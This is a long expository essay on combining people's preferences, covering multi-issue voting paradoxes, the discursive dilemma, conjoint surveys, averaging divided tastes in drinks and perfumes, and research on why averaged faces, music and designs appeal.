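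Everyone can rank the winner last only if there are at least three yes-or-no features. *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) gives an example with two, in which five residents vote on a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two want only the pool, two want only the court, and one wants both. Both pass by three votes to two, although the first four residents rank having both last. The fifth resident gets their first choice. With two features someone always does, because any two majorities share at least one member, but three majorities may share none. In general, the smallest possible share of people who hold every winning answer is the sum of the winning shares, minus the number of features, plus one. For the eleven features of the American painting, the result is below zero, so the shares don't guarantee that anyone wanted all eleven.

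Lang and Xia also point out that the first four residents would find the questions awkward. A person who wants a pool only if there is no court has no straightforward answer to "Do you want a pool?" The example assumes that they answer as though the other vote will go the way they hope. Cautious residents might vote no on both and end up with neither.

### Separable preferences

The roommates and the first four residents have preferences that are not separable. A set of features is separable for a person if their ranking of the combinations within it stays the same whatever happens to the features outside it. The person's preferences are separable if every set of features is separable for them. Checking one feature at a time isn't enough, as another example from *Trouble in Direct Democracy* shows. Someone may always prefer a dessert with chocolate syrup to the same dessert without it, and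 likewise with milk and with ice cream. But if they can add only syrup or milk, they may choose syrup when there is ice cream to put it on and milk when there isn't.

When a person's preferences over yes-or-no features are separable, the opposite of their best combination is their worst, the opposite of their second best is their second worst, and so on. Dave's preferences are not separable, because his favourite is YYN but he ranks YYY last instead of NNY. This symmetry also means that separable preferences rule out the roommates' disaster. A winner that everyone ranked last would have to be the opposite of everyone's favourite, but each answer in a majority winner appears in at least half of the favourites.

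Separable preferences don't rule out a result that everyone likes less than some alternative, as Lang and Xia note. Suppose a playground has three donors. One badly wants swings, another a pond and the third a climbing wall. Each donor gains three points from the item they want and loses one point for each of the others, because it takes up space. Every item loses by two votes to one, so they build nothing and each gets zero points. Building everything would have given each of them one point. Their preferences are separable, but the votes don't record how much anyone cares, so feature-by-feature majority can reject everything that a few people love and the rest would put up with.

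The donors could solve the problem by trading votes. Lacy and Niou found that vote-trading prevents outcomes that everyone ranks last, and argued that trading is easier in legislatures than in referendums. People who answer a telephone poll separately have no chance to trade.

With three yes-or-no features, only 96 of the 40,320 possible strict rankings of the eight combinations are separable. People don't pick their rankings at random, though, and many decisions really are unrelated, so this small proportion is weak evidence for Lang and Xia's view that separability is unlikely in practice. For pictures, better evidence against separability comes from the letters to Dia from people whose taste in brushstrokes or colour depended on the painting.

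### When most people lose on most features

Even when preferences are separable and everyone considers the features equally important, choosing the majority's option on each feature can disappoint most people. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the problem in 1976. This version comes from *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, by Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer.

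| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues on which the voter wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | |

The result grants nine of the fifteen wishes, but six of those belong to voters 4 and 5. These two get everything they asked for, so this isn't a case of something nobody wants. The other three voters lose on two of the three issues, and in a straight vote they would replace the whole package with its exact opposite. Changing the third answer to "no" would give four of the five voters their way on at least two issues. According to Baharav and colleagues, when the issues have equal weight, there is always a package that at least as many people support as oppose and that matches the feature-by-feature winner on more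 than half of the issues.

By Carl Wagner's rule of three-fourths, from 1983, the paradox can't occur if the winning side averages at least 75% across the issues. Suppose more than half the voters lose on most issues. Those voters get fewer than half of their wishes, and the rest get at most all of theirs, so the winning side's average must be below 75%. Baharav and colleagues extend the rule to issues of unequal importance. They also show that if every issue is won with at least 75%, and voters agree on how important each one is, no other package can beat the feature-by-feature winner. In the painting poll, the six answers with outright majorities average 66%, and only the outdoor scene got more than 75%, so neither rule applies.

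Another safe case doesn't need large majorities. It must be possible to order the issues, swapping yes and no on some of them if necessary, so that each voter's answers change at most once along the row. Here too, the voters must agree on how important the issues are. For example, readers might be asked whether a novel should be longer than 100 pages, then 200, then 300. Each reader says yes up to some point and no after it, and the majority's answers pick out a middling length that no other set of answers can beat. Baharav and colleagues give a fast test for this pattern. They also prove that, without the pattern, it is computationally hard to find out whether any package can beat the feature-by-feature winner, meaning that no known method works quickly in every large case.

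These guarantees all assume that people judge a package by adding up the features they agree with, so the guarantees do not apply to the roommates.

### Consistent people and an inconsistent result

The combined answers can also contradict one another. The standard example is the discursive dilemma, which grew out of studies of court decisions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit first treated it mathematically in 2002. In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

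| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a valid contract? | Yes | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Did the defendant break it? | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Is the defendant liable? | Yes | No | No | **No** |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the three answers that win a majority can't all be right. The contradiction is logical and doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

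Grandi shows that when everyone's answers meet a requirement, the majority's answers are certain to meet it too if and only if the requirement can be broken down into conditions that each involve no more than two yes-or-no answers. "Not both a pool and a court" is safe because if both passed, at least one person must have voted for both, which the requirement rules out. The liability rule and the roommates' budget each involve three answers at once, so majority voting can violate them. The cycles that Condorcet found in majority rankings have the same cause.

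By this reasoning, Washington and the hippopotamus should not have appeared together. If 56% of people had wanted a historical figure in their ideal picture and 51% had wanted a wild animal, at least 7% would have wanted both. But these respondents had only preferred those things to the alternatives offered, without asking for them.

Grandi's result also covers only questions with two answers. With more options, a split vote can produce a contradiction between just two features. Suppose 40% of readers favour a tax and all like the same opening, while the 60% who oppose it divide equally between two other openings but agree on an ending. The opening that argues for the tax wins with 40% and the ending that argues against it wins with 60%, which produces an inconsistent report that no reader wanted.

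### Voting on combinations

One remedy is to have people judge whole combinations, or bundles. Brams and colleagues suggest approval voting, in which people tick every bundle they find acceptable, or a ranking of the bundles. The roommates would then certainly avoid buying everything. But the number of bundles makes this difficult. In an example from Lang and Xia, a group choosing a shared menu with six options for each of four items has 1,296 possible menus.

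Asking people only for their favourite bundle is easier, but it can split the vote among many bundles. In the example with 13 voters, YNN, NYN and NNY would tie for first place. NNN would beat each of them by seven votes to six if voters prefer the bundle that matches their views on more proposals. A shortlist keeps the task manageable but gives much of the decision to whoever draws it up.

### Deciding one feature at a time

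Another remedy is to decide the features in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. The roommates would approve the grill by two votes to one. Knowing this, Mike and Pete would vote against the table, since each would now rather have the internet with the grill. All three would then vote for the internet. They would end up with Pete's first choice, which is the second choice of the other two.

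If people vote sincerely, a separate vote on the last feature ensures that the outcome isn't everyone's last choice, because that vote is between two complete bundles and the winner has beaten the other. This guarantee is modest, as Lang and Xia show with a case that has three issues and eight possible outcomes. Nearly half the voters rank the sequential winner last, nearly half rank it second to last, and the one remaining voter ranks it fifth. All of them prefer the same four alternatives to it.

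Strategic voting can make the result worse. In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) assume that voters know one another's preferences and plan ahead. Their theorem implies that with ten yes-or-no issues and at least 201 voters, the winner can be an outcome that every voter ranks below the same 969 others. This is a worst case, and people answering a poll about art are unlikely to know enough about one another to vote this way. But Xia and colleagues also show that the order of the issues can strongly affect the result, which is a problem even for a well-meaning organizer.

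Lang and Xia recommend settling features in an order where each person's view on a feature depends only on features already settled. A group choosing a meal could settle the main course before the wine, and a painter could settle the subject and style before asking about brushstrokes. This requires a new round of interviews for each feature. Interviewers could avoid the extra rounds by asking conditional questions in a single sitting, such as "If there is a lake, do you want people beside it?", but covering every possible sequence of earlier decisions takes seven questions for three yes-or-no features and 1,023 for ten.

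### Conjoint surveys

Market researchers often use a compromise called a conjoint survey. They show each respondent a few complete descriptions with randomly varied features, ask which one the respondent prefers, and use many such choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a description's appeal. The simplest version gives every feature a fixed value and adds the values up, so it ignores the problem that one feature's appeal can depend on the others. A better version includes interaction terms, which are extra values for particular combinations. For example, a negative term could account for people liking historical figures and wild animals separately but disliking them together.

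Eleven two-option features have 55 possible pairs, so the researchers need many more answers to estimate all the pairwise terms reliably. They may leave out the 165 possible sets of three to save money, but the roommates example shows how this can make a model's prediction wrong. If buying nothing scores zero, then in a model with only single and pairwise terms, the score for buying all three things must equal the sum of the scores for the three pairs minus the sum of the scores for the three single purchases. Each roommate prefers every pair to every single purchase, so this score is always positive. The model would therefore predict that they would all rather buy everything than nothing, however many times the researchers had asked them about one or two purchases.

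## Averaging tastes that are divided

Some features lie on a scale, such as the sweetness of a drink, the length of a novel or the formality of a chatbot's replies. A maker can set such a feature to the average of the levels people want. Whether the result is any good depends on how far apart people's favourite levels are and how much they mind getting a different one.

Suppose half of a group like their tea at a sweetness of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other half like it at 8. The mean is 5, which is nobody's favourite, though it may still be the best single tea to serve.

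### How dissatisfaction grows with distance

Suppose dissatisfaction equals the square of the distance from a person's favourite. At 5, everyone is three units away and has a dissatisfaction of 9. At 2, half of the group have a dissatisfaction of zero and the other half, six units away, have 36, for an average of 18. The mean always gives the smallest average squared distance, so 5 is the best choice by this measure. Choosing the mean for this reason assumes that a miss of six units is four times as bad as a miss of three.

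If dissatisfaction is proportional to distance, all levels from 2 to 8 are tied. Moving the tea one unit towards half of the people moves it one unit away from the others, so the average distance is always 3.

The result changes again if people accept any tea within two units of their favourite and refuse everything else. Any tea from 0 to 4 or from 6 to 10 now pleases half of the group. Everyone refuses the teas between 4 and 6, including 5.

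A general condition covers all three cases. Let L(d) be the dissatisfaction from a miss of d units, with L(0) = 0, and let two equal groups have favourites that are 2D apart. The midpoint costs everyone L(D). Choosing one group's favourite costs half of the people nothing and the other half L(2D), an average of L(2D)/2. The midpoint is therefore better when

L(2D) > 2 × L(D).

In words, splitting the difference beats taking a side only if missing by twice as much is more than twice as bad.

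The same condition determines whether each person would rather have 5 for certain or toss a coin between 2 and 8. If a miss twice as large is less than twice as bad, everyone prefers the coin toss to the compromise. This conclusion doesn't require comparing one person's dissatisfaction with another's.

In real life, dissatisfaction probably grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, because a tea that someone pours away can't get much worse. A bell curve around each person's favourite has this shape. With two equal groups, average liking peaks at the midpoint only if their favourites are no more than two standard deviations apart, which for the tea means a standard deviation of at least 3. If it is 4, and perfect liking counts as 1, average liking is 0.75 at the midpoint of 5 and 0.66 at one group's favourite of 2. If it is 2, the averages are 0.32 and 0.51. Whether the midpoint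 tea is a good compromise therefore depends on how tolerant people are, which a survey of favourite levels alone doesn't measure.

Voting doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose fifty people like level 2, fifty like level 8, and one likes level 5. If everyone chooses between two levels at a time by voting for the one closer to their favorite, 5 beats every other level by 51 votes to 50, even if the other hundred people would refuse to drink it.

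### Drinks and perfumes

*Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* describes a study in which researchers had 100 people taste five sugar solutions and classified each person as a sweet-liker or sweet-disliker by their rating of the strongest solution. The last row below combines the two groups in proportion to their size.

| Sugar, grams per litre | 17 | 34 | 72 | 144 | 284 |
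|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking, 28 sweet-likers | −7.6 | −5.9 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 51.1 |
| Liking, 72 sweet-dislikers | 8.3 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 6.7 | −16.4 |
| Liking, everyone | 3.8 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 2.5 |

The classification guaranteed a large gap for the strongest drink, but the sweet-likers also rated the two weakest drinks lower than the other group did. The combined ratings look like those of a population that enjoys moderate sweetness, which roughly describes the larger group, but the sweet-likers' ratings keep rising as the drinks get sweeter. Both groups like the 72-gram drink at least a little, so it is a tolerable compromise, although the sweet-likers miss out on most of the enjoyment they could have had.

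In *Sensory segmentation of fragrance preferences*, a paper on perfume, Howard Moskowitz (1986) argued that the smooth hump in average liking comes from combining people who may like the lowest level best with others who like the highest. That isn't always the explanation. In British and American taste tests, *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* found one group whose liking rose with sugar, another whose liking fell, and a third that preferred a middle level.

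In Moskowitz's study, women rated 15 fragrances without knowing the brands. He fitted a curve to each woman's ratings to estimate her favourite level of each quality, then sorted the women into three groups with similar favourites. On a 100-point scale of floweriness, the best level was 47 for the whole panel but 60, 42 and 30 for the three groups. For spiciness, it was 37 for the whole panel and 30, 37 and 52 for the groups. A perfume designed for the whole panel would therefore have been too flowery for some women and not flowery enough for others.

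Moskowitz's groups are weaker evidence for divided tastes than they appear. A clustering procedure can divide people into three groups even if their favourites are spread evenly along the scale. Moskowitz considered whether his groups were statistical artifacts, and answered that studies of coffee and other products had found such groups too. He also fitted quadratic curves, which assume that liking falls with the square of the distance from the favourite. The average of such curves is always another quadratic curve with a single peak. So his method could show that women had different favourites, but not that they would reject a compromise.

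Other studies support him on coffee. In *Consumer preferences for black coffee are spread over a wide range*, Cotter, Batali and colleagues (2021) gave 118 coffee drinkers brews that differed in strength, extraction and temperature. The drinkers fell into two groups that differed mainly in how they responded to strength, and the researchers concluded that the industry should reconsider the single "ideal" region on its standard brewing chart. The psychologist David Booth and a co-author found three separate peaks in the caffeine level people preferred in their usual coffee. These peaks are better evidence of distinct groups than a clustering result, because they appear in the distribution of people's own favourites.

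Moskowitz (1992) later reported in *Sensory Segmentation* that groups based on how people's liking changed with a product's qualities were often "polar opposites", while groups based on people's stated likes and dislikes were more similar. If the same is true of art, the telephone polls may have made Americans' tastes in paintings look more alike than they are.

### The majority fallacy

Marketing scholars call a related mistake the "majority fallacy", which they trace to Alfred Kuehn and Ralph Day's 1962 article "Strategy of Product Quality" in the *Harvard Business Review*. A firm commits it by designing for the taste of the largest group of buyers and forgetting that its rivals have done the same. By the end of the 1970s the idea was standard in teaching on product positioning, and *Discovering the Majority Fallacy (1979)* describes a classroom game that lets students work it out for themselves.

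Suppose 60% of buyers like medium coffee, 20% like it mild and 20% like it strong, and five firms already sell medium. A sixth medium coffee can expect about 10% of the market, while the only strong coffee could get 20%. Most people would still choose medium in a taste test, so a firm that relied on the test would choose the less profitable product.

The fallacy is about competition, so it matters less to a council designing one square than to the maker of a song or a chatbot, whose audience can choose another. A tea with a sweetness of 5 might get respectable ratings when people taste it on its own, yet sell to no one when the shop also stocks teas with a sweetness of 2 and 8.

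### Measuring shared and private taste

Researchers often report agreement using Cronbach's alpha, which can be high even when individuals agree very little. Alpha estimates how closely one group's average ratings would match those of another group of the same size. If the ratings of n people have an average correlation of r with one another, alpha is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Hönekopp (2006) pointed out in *Once More* that 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 produce an alpha of 0.90. With 1,001 people, the number in the American painting poll, a correlation of 0.01 would give 0.91. Surveying another 1,001 people would then produce nearly the same averages, even though two people's tastes would typically have almost nothing in common.

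A low correlation between people doesn't prove that their tastes differ either, because they may just be rating carelessly. Hönekopp therefore had people rate the same faces twice, a week apart, and split the variation in their ratings into parts. Differences between the faces' average ratings reflect shared taste. If Ana rates one face well above its average both times, that is private taste, while changes between her two ratings are mostly noise. The private share of lasting taste is then

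private variance / (private variance + shared variance).

If Ana rates every face two points below average, she may like them all less or may just rate more strictly. Hönekopp calculated the private share under each interpretation.

| Faces | Judges | Private share, ignoring people's overall level | Private share, counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 white | 31 white | 49% | 57% |
| 60 Asian, Black and white | 31 Asian, Black and white | 56% | 65% |
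| 54 white | 100 students | 44% | 57% |

In the last experiment, people who gave lower ratings tended to spend less time looking at the faces, which suggests they weren't only being strict. On either calculation, private taste matters about as much as shared taste. In the mixed group, the face with the best average rating ranked 30th out of 60 for one judge.

These shares depend heavily on which faces people compare. When Hönekopp looked only at the half of the faces with middling average ratings, the private share rose to 84%. Among the most and least attractive quarters combined, it was 35%. The amount of private variation hardly changed, but shared variation was much larger when the set included both very attractive and very unattractive faces. Similarly, discarding the options that most people dislike leaves a shortlist with similar averages, and most of the remaining disagreement is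 then likely to be private. The average is therefore more useful for removing bad options than for choosing among good ones.

### Faces, landscapes and art

People's tastes differ more for some kinds of things than for others. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, had separate groups of people judge faces, landscapes, building interiors, building exteriors and artworks. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, used Vessel's data to recalculate one measure of agreement, the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. It was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for exteriors and 0.31 for art.

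In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They again agreed with each other more about landscapes. Each person's own judgments were equally consistent for both, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

One person's ratings correlate more strongly with a group's average than with another person's ratings. In a large group, the correlation with the average is roughly the square root of the correlation between two people, so 0.31 for art implies only about 0.1 between two people. At that level of agreement, 80 judges produce an alpha of 0.90. Because the correlation is still positive, *Beautiful nature* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, overstated the disagreement when it announced that "one person's favorite artwork was likely to be another person's least favorite".

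Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes affect most people's behaviour in similar ways, while art and architecture don't. Whatever the reason, the difference between landscapes and art matters for *America's Most Wanted* because people may agree on which lake is beautiful and still disagree about which painting of it they want.

Later studies support only part of this pattern. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, reanalysed ratings by 1,547 Australian twins, using one twin from each pair to measure disagreement. Lasting differences between individuals, including how generously they rated overall, accounted for 69% of all variation in ratings for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. Abstract images divided people most, as Vessel's results would suggest, but faces divided them more than scenes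 did.

Bruder and colleagues tested the idea with voices by having 62 people in Germany rate 330 recordings of 22 Brazilian singers, twice. They predicted that people would agree most about lullabies, then pop, then opera, because they expected more agreement about more "natural" singing. Instead, people agreed about opera as much as about lullabies, and more than about pop. Half of the listeners liked opera, so they may have learned common standards for it. Leaving out differences in people's average ratings, the private share was 61% for lullabies and opera, 74% for pop and 75% for ordinary speech. Alpha was at least 0.90 for every style.

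### What an average can predict

The private share also roughly measures how well an average represents any one person. If the share is b, the correlation between a person's lasting taste and the shared taste is √(1 − b). For faces, b is about one half, so the correlation is about 0.71. For pop singing it is 0.51, so shared taste accounts for only about a quarter of the lasting variation in what a typical listener likes. When taste is more private, we can infer less about a person from the average, however many people contributed to it.

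A high private share doesn't necessarily mean that people form two camps, since favourites scattered along a scale can produce the same figure as favourites bunched at 2 and 8. To check, a maker can let each person try several levels and then plot everyone's favourite. If the plot has two humps, the maker should also offer people the middle level, with the option of taking nothing. The maker can compromise if most people accept it, but if most refuse, it is better to choose one side or make two versions.

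## Why averages and typical examples are liked, and when they are not

Sweetening a tea to the mean of everyone's favourite levels averages their preferences. Psychologists have more often averaged objects, for example by blending photographs of many faces into one, and they have found that people usually like the blend.

These results don't carry over directly to a poll. Each face in a blend already has a nose that suits its cheeks, and the blend keeps much of that fit. Thirty people's separate opinions about noses and cheeks may not combine into a coherent face. Still, if most people like typical things, those things will score well whenever a maker pools ratings, even if the maker isn't trying to produce an average.

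### Blended faces

In the 1870s the English scientist Francis Galton made composite portraits by briefly exposing one photographic plate to each of a series of faces. He hoped that a composite of convicts would reveal a criminal type. In "Composite Portraits" (1878), he reported that the composites were better looking than the men in them, because the "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared. John Stoddard noticed much the same in 1886 with composites of American scientists and of graduating students at Smith College.

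Both men were giving their own impressions. The first systematic test came a century later, in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average* (1990). Langlois and Roggman digitized photographs of men and women, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and had adults rate the composites and the originals. In all six samples, three of men and three of women, the raters found the composites more attractive than almost all of the faces that went into them. They also rated composites of many faces as more attractive than composites of a few.

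Blending faces smooths the skin and makes them more symmetric, so raters may have liked those changes rather than averageness itself. In *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness*, Rhodes and Tremewan (1996) used a caricature program to move the features of a single face towards or away from the average. Faces became more attractive as they approached the average, and caricatures were not attractive. In *Are Average Facial Configurations Attractive Only Because of Their Symmetry?*, Rhodes, Sumich and Byatt (1999) made all the images perfectly symmetric and found that averageness still affected attractiveness.

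### Dogs, watches and cars

People find average faces attractive, and the same preference extends to some animals and objects. *The Attractiveness of Nonface Averages* (Halberstadt and Rhodes, 2000) found a strong relationship between averageness and attractiveness for dogs, birds and wristwatches. In *It's not just average faces that are attractive* (2003), they used digital images to make birds, fish and cars more or less average, and the more average versions were again more attractive. One explanation for the preference in faces is that an average face signals good health, so people evolved to find it attractive in a mate, but this doesn't explain the preference for average animals and objects.

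An average car also tends to look familiar, but some familiar cars, such as London taxis, look unlike the average car. When Halberstadt and Rhodes controlled for how familiar each picture seemed, averageness still predicted the appeal of birds and fish, but not of cars. In their earlier study, they also couldn't rule out familiarity as the reason people liked average watches.

They suggested that people may have a special liking for average features in living things, on top of a general liking for the familiar. The results for cars and watches are more relevant to someone making a picture or a song, and they suggest that an artifact gains little from being average unless it is also familiar. This fits Danto's suggestion that calendars may have formed everyone's idea of art, which would explain why people in so many countries want blue landscapes.

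### Averaged piano performances

Music is easier to average than most art, because every pianist who plays a piece plays the same notes in the same order. *The Detectability of Local Deviations from a Typical Expressive Timing Pattern* (Repp, 1998) describes how Repp averaged piano performances. Nine skilled pianists each played the opening of Chopin's Etude in E major three times on a digital piano. Repp averaged the duration of each of 36 short intervals between notes across the 27 renditions, and averaged the loudness of the notes in the same way.

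The pianists tended to slow down in the same places, so the average kept the timing they shared and lost most of what was peculiar to one rendition, whether a slip of the finger or an inspired hesitation. If one pianist in nine holds a note for an extra 90 milliseconds every time, the note is only 10 milliseconds longer in the average. Trained listeners missed many of the much larger changes, of 50 to 100 milliseconds, that Repp asked them to detect.

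In 1997, Repp tested how performances with averaged timing sound. According to Wöllner (2013), in *How to quantify individuality in music performance?*, experienced listeners ranked them higher in quality than performances with one pianist's timing, for both students and professionals, but lower in individuality. Goebl formed a similar impression when he averaged 22 Viennese pianists' performances of two Chopin pieces on a computer-controlled grand piano. In *Analysis of piano performance* (1999), he called the results acceptable and accurate, but lacking in individuality and a bit monotonous.

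Typical timing seems safe, but it explains little of what makes a performance good. In a later study, Repp found that measures of timing and dynamics accounted for only 9 to 18% of the variation in judges' ratings of real recordings. When he played one judge synthesized performances that differed only in timing, timing accounted for 53%. An experiment that varies only one property makes that property look important. Repp concluded that listeners accept very different patterns of timing and dynamics in the same piece if other things, such as tone, are right.

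### Processing fluency

Psychologists call the ease with which the mind takes something in "processing fluency", and Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) based a general theory of aesthetic pleasure on it. The theory explains the appeal of averages in four steps. First, a person who sees many members of a category learns what they have in common. Second, the closer a new member is to the prototype (the most typical or average member), the faster and more easily the person recognizes it. Third, easy recognition feels mildly good, probably because it means that the mind has made no error and that the thing resembles others that did no harm. Finally, the person takes this feeling as a response to the thing itself and judges it attractive.

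In *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind* (2006), Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues tested the account with dot patterns, which have no bearing on health or mating. In the first experiment, they made two prototypes, each with eight dots placed at random on a grid, and never showed them to anyone. They then moved the dots to make versions at four levels of distortion. At the mildest level, each dot had a 75% chance of staying in place, and at the two strongest levels every dot moved.

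Students first looked at 80 of these patterns, labelled "Acks" or "Blubs" according to the prototype they came from. They then rated the attractiveness of 120 new patterns and sorted the same 120 into Acks and Blubs as fast as they could. Their sorting time measured fluency. A second experiment replaced the random prototypes with a square and a diamond, still made of dots.

| | Random dots | Square and diamond |
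|---|---|---|
| Students | 68 | 66 |
| Correlation between distortion and sorting time | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Correlation between distortion and attractiveness | −0.37 | −0.80 |
| Correlation between sorting time and attractiveness | −0.48 | −0.78 |
| Correlation between distortion and attractiveness, with sorting time held constant | −0.20 | −0.62 |

Students sorted the more distorted patterns more slowly and liked them less, as the theory predicts. If fluency fully explained this, the correlations in the last row would be close to zero. For the random dots, the correlation is clearly smaller than the second one, but for the square and diamond most of the relationship remains. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that a distorted square may also look bad because it is a poor example of a square, or because it has lost its symmetry.

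These correlations compare patterns after averaging over students, so they don't show how strongly any one student preferred typical patterns. The researchers also didn't change a pattern's fluency while keeping the pattern the same, but other experiments have. Winkielman and colleagues cite evidence that people judge the same picture more favourably when they see it for longer or in a clearer form, whether they are asked how pretty it is or how ugly.

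A third experiment tested whether there was a feeling behind the ratings. The researchers placed electrodes over the smiling and frowning muscles of 21 students. In each of ten rounds, the students saw 15 distortions of a prototype for a second each. They then saw the prototype itself, which was new to them, and the prototype of another category, which they had not been prepared for. The prepared prototype produced more activity in the smiling muscle, and the students rated it higher. The muscle result was just within the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, while the rating result narrowly missed it. Winkielman and colleagues call the preference "genuine, if mild", which suggests that a typical picture will please people only a little.

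People don't always give higher ratings to what is easier to follow. Wöllner and colleagues recorded the movements of twelve orchestral conductors, averaged them, and displayed the results as moving points of light. People tapped along more accurately with the averaged conductors than with the individual ones, but didn't rate the averages significantly higher in quality and found the individuals more expressive. Because a conductor's beat has a practical use, an orchestra might sensibly choose the average for a difficult rhythm and an individual for the concert.

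### Better than average

Researchers can also combine faces from a group to make one that is more attractive than the group's average. In 1994 the psychologist David Perrett and his colleagues averaged photographs of a group of women's faces, then averaged only the faces that raters had found most attractive. People preferred the second composite. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between the two composites by half, people liked the result even more. If the whole group averaged 50 on some measure of the eyes and the most attractive faces averaged 54, the exaggerated face would measure 56.

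Rhodes and Tremewan's unattractive caricatures exaggerated whatever made a particular face unusual, such as a large chin or close-set eyes, while Perrett's team exaggerated only in the direction that raters already favoured, so the two results need not conflict. Averaging everything in a category discards information about which members people like. A maker who has that information can improve on the average by moving away from it in the preferred direction, at least for a short distance. The experiment gives no reason to think that a face with a value of 80 would be better still.

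### Blends of familiar faces

The effect can reverse when people know the original faces. Halberstadt and colleagues (2013) had people in New Zealand and the Netherlands rate blends of celebrities' faces. The raters found blends of foreign celebrities, whom they didn't know, more attractive than the original faces, but they found blends of local celebrities less attractive than the originals. The most likely reason is that people who know both faces try to recognize one person and can't settle on which, so they find the blend hard to take in, while people who know neither face find it easy.

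A composer who blends two tunes might have the same problem. Listeners who know neither tune may find the mixture pleasant, but those who know both may keep hearing one interrupt the other. This is a guess, because Halberstadt's team tested only faces. If it is right, makers should be more careful about averaging famous works than obscure ones.

### Blends across categories

The appeal of an average depends on which category people compare it with. *Locating attractiveness in the face space* reports that African and Caucasian faces were more attractive when closer to the average of their own group. Being close to the other group's average gave no clear benefit once the researchers controlled for distance from the face's own group average.

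Whether people find a blend of two categories attractive depends on what they are trying to do. Halberstadt and Winkielman (2014) found that people liked faces blended from two ethnic groups less if they had first had to sort the faces by group. Owen and colleagues (2016) found that people disliked blends of men's and women's faces if they had just sorted the faces by sex, but not if they had sorted them by something unrelated to sex. The faces were the same in both cases, and the drop in liking tracked how hard they were to sort. Fluency therefore depends on the viewer's task as well as on the object.

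Blending across categories can also go wrong for the simpler reason that the parts may not correspond. Twenty sponge cake recipes average to a workable sponge cake because they use much the same ingredients and differ mainly in the amounts. The average of a sponge cake and a lamb stew has half the sugar of the cake and half the lamb of the stew, and isn't a recognizable kind of dish. Faces can be averaged because they have two eyes and a mouth in roughly the same places, and Repp's piano performances can be averaged because all the pianists played from the same score. Most paintings have no such common layout, so averaging a thousand of them point by point would produce a brownish blur.

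So averaging should produce something smooth and pleasant within one category, but something awkward across categories. *America's Most Wanted* is not strictly an average, since Washington and the hippopotamus are each easy to recognize. But a viewer trying to classify the picture will hesitate between a historical portrait, a wildlife scene and a holiday snapshot, much as the people in these experiments hesitated over the faces. With only the lake and trees, the picture would be easy to classify. By the same reasoning, Comitta's thriller should be easier to like than the painting, because readers can recognize the borrowed genre.

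### Novelty

People don't want to hear the most typical song over and over, so ease can't be all that matters. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971) that pleasure rises with novelty and complexity up to a point, then falls. People find something dull when it is completely predictable, and unpleasant when they can't connect it with anything they know.

Typical things are rarely novel, so it is hard to measure the value of either quality separately. *"Most advanced, yet acceptable"* (Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen, 2003), named after a motto of the industrial designer Raymond Loewy, reports three studies of consumer products that separated the two. Neither typicality nor novelty seemed to predict which designs people liked until the other was held constant. People then preferred the more typical of equally novel designs and the more novel of equally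 typical ones. The two effects were about equally strong, and experts and non-experts gave them similar weight.

The effect of novelty on liking can hide the effect of typicality. Suppose typicality and novelty each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at −0.8. Liking is the sum of the two, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.6. The correlation between typicality and liking is then only 0.23, because more typical designs tend to be less novel, which offsets most of the gain in liking. With novelty held constant, the correlation is 0.71.

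Makers should therefore look for changes that add novelty without making the thing harder to recognize, such as an unusual handle on an otherwise typical kettle. A poll about separate features is a poor way to find such changes, because respondents are unlikely to ask for a handle that nobody has designed yet.

### Kitsch and repeated viewing

Two of Kulka's conditions for kitsch are that people instantly recognize the subject and that the work does little to enrich it. These conditions amount to high fluency and low novelty, so kitsch should please people at first sight but hold their interest poorly.

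The theory of fluency predicts that people will like a picture more after seeing it several times, because repetition makes it easier to take in. James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, reported such an effect in 2003 after showing students slides of Impressionist paintings during a lecture course. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin and colleagues tested the idea with kitsch. They compared the Victorian painter John Everett Millais with Thomas Kinkade, an American who sold enormous numbers of prints of glowing cottages and whom critics generally despise. Students who had seen Kinkade's paintings repeatedly in lectures liked them less than students who had not. The same exposure produced no comparable fall in liking for Millais's paintings.

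This is the most direct evidence that people like kitsch less as they see more of it, but it comes from one group of students and only two painters, Kinkade and Millais, who differ in many ways besides kitschiness. University students may also tire of a painted cottage sooner than Kinkade's customers do. The experiment doesn't establish whether the students noticed faults in the paintings or were merely bored. Either way, a rating after one brief look would have overestimated how much they would like Kinkade later.

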